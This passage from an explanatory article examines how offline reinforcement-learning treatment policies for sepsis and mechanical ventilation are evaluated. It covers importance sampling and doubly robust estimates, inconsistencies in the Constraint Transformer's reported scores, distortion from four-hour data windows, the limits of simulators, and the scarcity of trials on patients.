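The clinicians' probabilities are estimates too. If a program overstates the ratio by 10% in every window of a stay, the weight after ten windows is 2.6 times its correct value.

In their sepsis experiments, Sun and Tang gave a reward of 100 for survival and 0 for death, so a score is roughly a survival percentage. The clinicians scored 94.09. One learned policy scored 96.88, but that score was based on very little data, with an effective sample size of 2.19 from a test set of about 2,750 patients. Scores were generally close to 100 when the effective sample size was small and fell as it grew. Four policies in their more stable training set-up had effective sample sizes above 300 and scored between 92.7 and 94.1, so none was clearly better than the clinicians.

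### Adding a model's prediction

Doubly robust estimation starts from a model's prediction of how the new policy would perform, then uses the records to correct it. For a single decision, it averages this quantity over patients:

V̂(s) + ρ · (r − R̂(s, a))

V̂(s) is the reward that the model predicts under the new policy, R̂(s, a) is its prediction for the treatment the patient actually received, r is the actual reward, and ρ is the ratio π(a | s) / π_b(a | s). For a whole stay, the program works backwards from the last window:

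Vₜ = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ · (rₜ + γVₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ))

where Q̂ is the predicted return after the recorded treatment.

Suppose each patient gets one treatment decision, and 75% survive on A and 50% on B. A policy that gives A to 80% of patients has a true survival rate of 70%. If the model wrongly predicts 90% survival on A, its estimate of the policy's survival rate is 82%. Half of the recorded patients received A, and their survival rate was 15 points lower than predicted. The policy gives A 1.6 times as often as the clinicians did, so the correction is 0.5 × 1.6 × (−0.15) = −0.12, which brings the estimate back to 70%.

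The method is "doubly robust" because it is right on average if either the model or the clinicians' probabilities are right. But the correction only works where clinicians gave the treatments the new policy would choose. If the new policy would never have given a patient's first treatment, ρ is zero in the first window and that patient's estimate is the model's prediction, uncorrected.

Both methods also assume that the state includes everything that influenced both treatment and outcome. If the state omits something that did, they can favour withholding vasopressors for much the same reason as ω does.

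### The Constraint Transformer's scores

Fang and colleagues calculated both kinds of estimate for the CDT policy with the learned cost. They compared it with other learning methods and with several deliberately naive policies, such as random treatment. They took the idea of naive baselines from Luo and colleagues, who argued in a 2024 position paper that reinforcement learning for treatment decisions "needs critical reexamination". Any serious method should beat such baselines, so including them also tests whether the estimator is working. Some of the scores are below; higher is better.

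| Policy | Sepsis, weighted importance sampling | Sepsis, doubly robust | Ventilation, weighted importance sampling | Ventilation, doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the minimum | −4.58 | −1.55 | 0.66 | −0.10 |
| Always the maximum | −4.62 | −0.19 | 1.01 | −0.10 |
| Random | −3.84 | −0.35 | 0.66 | −0.47 |
| Deep Q-network | −3.79 | −0.14 | −1.13 | −0.06 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −4.10 | −0.71 | 0.84 | −0.80 |
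| Batch-constrained Q-learning | −4.58 | −1.54 | 0.81 | −0.69 |
| CDT with the learned cost | −3.51 | −3.08 | 0.86 | −0.15 |

For sepsis, the policy with the learned cost scores best of all ten policies by weighted importance sampling and worst by doubly robust estimation. Both methods are supposed to estimate the same quantity, and they roughly agree for this policy (−3.51 and −3.08), but their estimates for the deep Q-network differ by 3.65. So at least one method must be badly wrong about the competing policies, but we can't tell which from the table.

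Neither ranking looks trustworthy. Weighted importance sampling ranks random doses above conservative Q-learning and batch-constrained Q-learning, and doubly robust estimation rates giving everyone the maximum dose of both drugs as nearly the best policy. That second result is probably little more than a model's extrapolation, since hardly any patients received the maximum dose of both drugs.

The ventilation scores have similar problems. The reward is 1 for survival and −1 for death, plus smaller amounts for changes in a severity score. The policy that always chooses the maximum settings scores 1.01, which would mean that almost every patient survived, while the learned policy scores 0.86. The maximum settings are an oxygen concentration above 55% and a pressure above 15 cmH₂O in the lungs at the end of each breath. Roggeveen and colleagues warn that too much of this pressure can reduce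 the heart's output and that too much oxygen is toxic to the lungs. When Fang and colleagues recalculated the scores by repeatedly resampling patients, the maximum policy fell to 0.70 and the learned policy only to 0.83, so a few stays probably produced the 1.01 by chance. But one of the naive baselines also scored 0.83 after resampling.

The paper reports no effective sample sizes, but there are signs that they were small. In sepsis, the minimum policy, batch-constrained Q-learning and a policy that alternates between treatments all score exactly −4.58, possibly because the same few stays dominate all three estimates. The learned policy also rarely matches the clinicians' choices, which reduces the number of stays that can be used to evaluate it. Its F1 score, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, is 0.17 in sepsis and 0.03 in ventilation, compared with 0.33 and 0.24 for conservative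 Q-learning.

The size of the sepsis scores is also puzzling. With the SOFA-based reward and ten windows per stay, a SOFA score that stays high lowers a patient's total reward by at most 2.5. For the total to reach −3.51, the SOFA score would also have to rise by about five points during the stay. That would be a poor average result for the best policy in the comparison. The evaluation may have used longer stays or a different scale, or it may have given most of the weight to the sickest patients.

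The baselines make the policy's vasopressor error of 1.13 even harder to explain. Never giving the drug has an error of 0.32, and always giving the maximum has an error of 0.89. A policy that stays between those two extremes can't have an error above √(0.32² + 0.89²), or about 0.95, even if it picks the worse extreme for every patient. The learned policy must therefore give doses above the baseline's maximum, or its doses are in different units. If the same doses went into the importance weights, the −3.51 could also be wrong.

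The best sepsis score by weighted importance sampling, −3.03, came from a version tested in a separate comparison, which used an LSTM, an older type of neural network for sequences, rather than the Constraint Transformer. The LSTM version did much worse in ventilation, at −1.05, and after resampling the two versions were almost equal in sepsis.

Above all, neither comparison includes a score for the clinicians' own treatment, so even a perfectly accurate −3.51 wouldn't show that the policy is better than current care. The figure also reflects SOFA scores, which are only indirectly related to deaths.

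### Testing a policy under more than one reward

A policy can also look good only because the evaluation uses the same reward that the policy was trained on. Roggeveen and colleagues examined this with 1,118 COVID-19 admissions to Dutch intensive care units. Their reward combined short-term measures of breathing with a final reward based on survival and length of stay. They trained 69,120 models with six weightings of the two parts, and evaluated each model with and without a rule that allowed only small changes in ventilator settings.

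Of the resulting 138,240 policies, 17,182 scored well at first. When the researchers evaluated these under the other five balances, 44% were suboptimal. A developer who had tried only one reward would have missed this. The check does not correct for hidden differences in how sick patients were, because every evaluation uses the same records. A similar test of the Constraint Transformer could score its policy on survival as well as on SOFA.

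### Do four-hour windows make policies unsafe?

All these estimates also assume four-hour windows. Sun and Tang found a small advantage for 1-hour and 2-hour steps, but they also found that shorter steps make evaluation harder. Among the policies they considered, the effective sample size reached more than 350 with 8-hour data but only about 80 with 1-hour data. Each additional decision is another chance for the policy to differ from the clinicians. If the policies in the earlier example differed as much in each of 40 one-hour windows, about 220,000 records would provide as much information as one patient treated under the new policy.

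Longer windows make the evaluation look more stable, but they can misrepresent what happened. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) measured this distortion in 12,238 intensive care patients who received insulin infusions. When a nurse or doctor changed the insulin rate in response to high or low blood sugar, the change typically came 14 minutes after a high reading and 8 minutes after a low one.

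They then grouped the data into windows of one to four hours and, like Sun and Tang, took each state from the window before the action. This precaution can itself reverse cause and effect when a measurement and the response to it fall in the same window. Suppose a patient's blood sugar is normal until 8:00 and rises sharply at 9:00, and clinicians respond with more insulin at 9:14. With four-hour windows starting at 8:00, the grouped data show a patient with normal blood sugar who receives more insulin and then has high blood sugar. More than 70% of the responses had their order reversed in this way, and the share rose with the length of the window.

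The same could happen with vasopressors. If blood pressure falls at 9:00 and a doctor raises the dose at 9:14, the higher dose may look in the records like the cause of the fall. A policy could learn that vasopressors lower blood pressure, and a cost function could learn that the doctor gave a large dose to a patient who didn't need it.

Frost and colleagues tested how much this matters for patients in a simulator of type 1 diabetes, which the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal tests. They used 30 virtual patients: 18 for training, 6 for choosing models and 6 for the final test. An ordinary reinforcement learning program, trained inside the simulator to be competent but imperfect, stood in for the clinician. Each of its decisions lasted a random time between 10 minutes and 2 hours. The researchers recorded 10 million steps of its treatment and prepared four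 versions of the data: the original, one that treated every 10-minute step as a new decision, one with 2-hour windows and one with 4-hour windows.

They trained three offline methods on each version, 50 times each, and ran the resulting policies in the simulator. With the original data, the two methods that try to improve on the clinician succeeded. With 4-hour windows, all three did worse than the simulated clinician and up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original data.

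Frost and colleagues checked the policies with fitted Q-evaluation, the usual method for past data, but it did not detect the problem. The method trains a model on the records to predict a policy's return. With data in 2-hour or 4-hour windows, it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times the clinician's for policies that in practice only matched the clinician or did worse. With the original data, its predictions for the two improving methods were fairly accurate. The evaluation data had the same distortions as the training data, so its predictions had the same errors.

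This is strong evidence that long windows can produce unsafe policies that look good in evaluation, but we can't tell from it how unsafe four-hour sepsis policies are. The simulated clinician acted at random intervals, whereas doctors tend to act when a patient gets worse, and blood sugar may not respond to insulin on the same timescale as blood pressure does to vasopressors. The trial also didn't include sequence models such as CDT. But the Constraint Transformer uses four-hour windows for its policy, cost and evaluation, so agreement among them wouldn't rule out this kind of error.

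### What simulators add

A simulator lets researchers run a policy and observe the result without reweighting patients. One simulator, MedGym, uses a neural network to correct the predictions of a simple physiological model. In one test, Wang and colleagues treated simulated sepsis patients using a policy with a safety limit, then trained offline methods on the resulting records. They ran every policy on ten simulated patients. The original policy achieved an average final SOFA score of 5.16 and always kept lactate at a safe level. Every offline policy in the main comparison ended with a worse average SOFA score, from 5.82 to 9.34, a failure that researchers might have missed if they had only hospital records.

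The simulated patients are less reliable than the precise scores make them seem. For one example patient, Wang and colleagues report a normalised squared error of 0.31 for a model fitted to that patient's own records, 0.78 for a model built from a group of similar patients, and 0.85 for one built from the whole population. On the usual definition, always predicting the patient's average would give an error of 1, so the models built from other patients did only slightly better. Researchers also can't use hospital records to check how MedGym, or the simulator behind the 78% fall in estimated mortality, responds to untried doses.

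MedGym lets a policy choose when to act, but it simulates only measurements and SOFA scores, not deaths. DTR-Bench, another set of simulated treatment tasks, uses fixed time steps, and Wang and colleagues say it doesn't test safety over the whole course of treatment.

Fang and colleagues wanted to use DTR-Bench, but it lacks the expert data their method needs. The simulated diabetes trial suggests that researchers could fill this gap by training a competent program inside the simulator and recording its decisions. They could give that program a hidden safety limit, such as a maximum dose that falls as kidney function worsens. They could then train the Constraint Transformer on the program's records and check whether the learned cost rises at the right doses for the right patients. Hospital records can't provide this test because nobody knows the true limit for each patient. Even if the method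 passed, researchers would still need to find out whether it works on real clinicians' records, since clinicians make mistakes and disagree.

### Tests on patients

Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare published between 2016 and 2026. Forty-five relied on past records alone, including the journal version of the Constraint Transformer. Two used simulators, and three included a trial with people:

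- a 2023 study of devices that adjust deep brain stimulation in Parkinson's disease
- a 2023 proof-of-concept trial of blood sugar control in type 2 diabetes
- a 2026 pilot study of digital therapy for incontinence after prostate surgery, which tested whether the approach was feasible

None of the three concerned sepsis or mechanical ventilation, and none set out to show that a policy saves lives in intensive care. The review lists standard or custom reinforcement learning methods for them and doesn't mention a cost learned from clinicians. The earlier studies of sepsis advice tested how clinicians respond to recommendations, which is a necessary step but doesn't show how patients would fare.

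A trial large enough to detect a difference in deaths would be expensive. If 20% of patients die under usual care and 17% would die with the policy's help, researchers would need about 5,200 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If the benefit were half as large because doctors followed only some of the advice, they would need nearly 22,000. Smaller trials could measure how long patients spend with low blood pressure, how often they develop an abnormal heart rhythm and how often doctors reject a dose. To find out whether the learned cost itself helps, researchers would have to compare two policies that differ only in whether they were trained with it.
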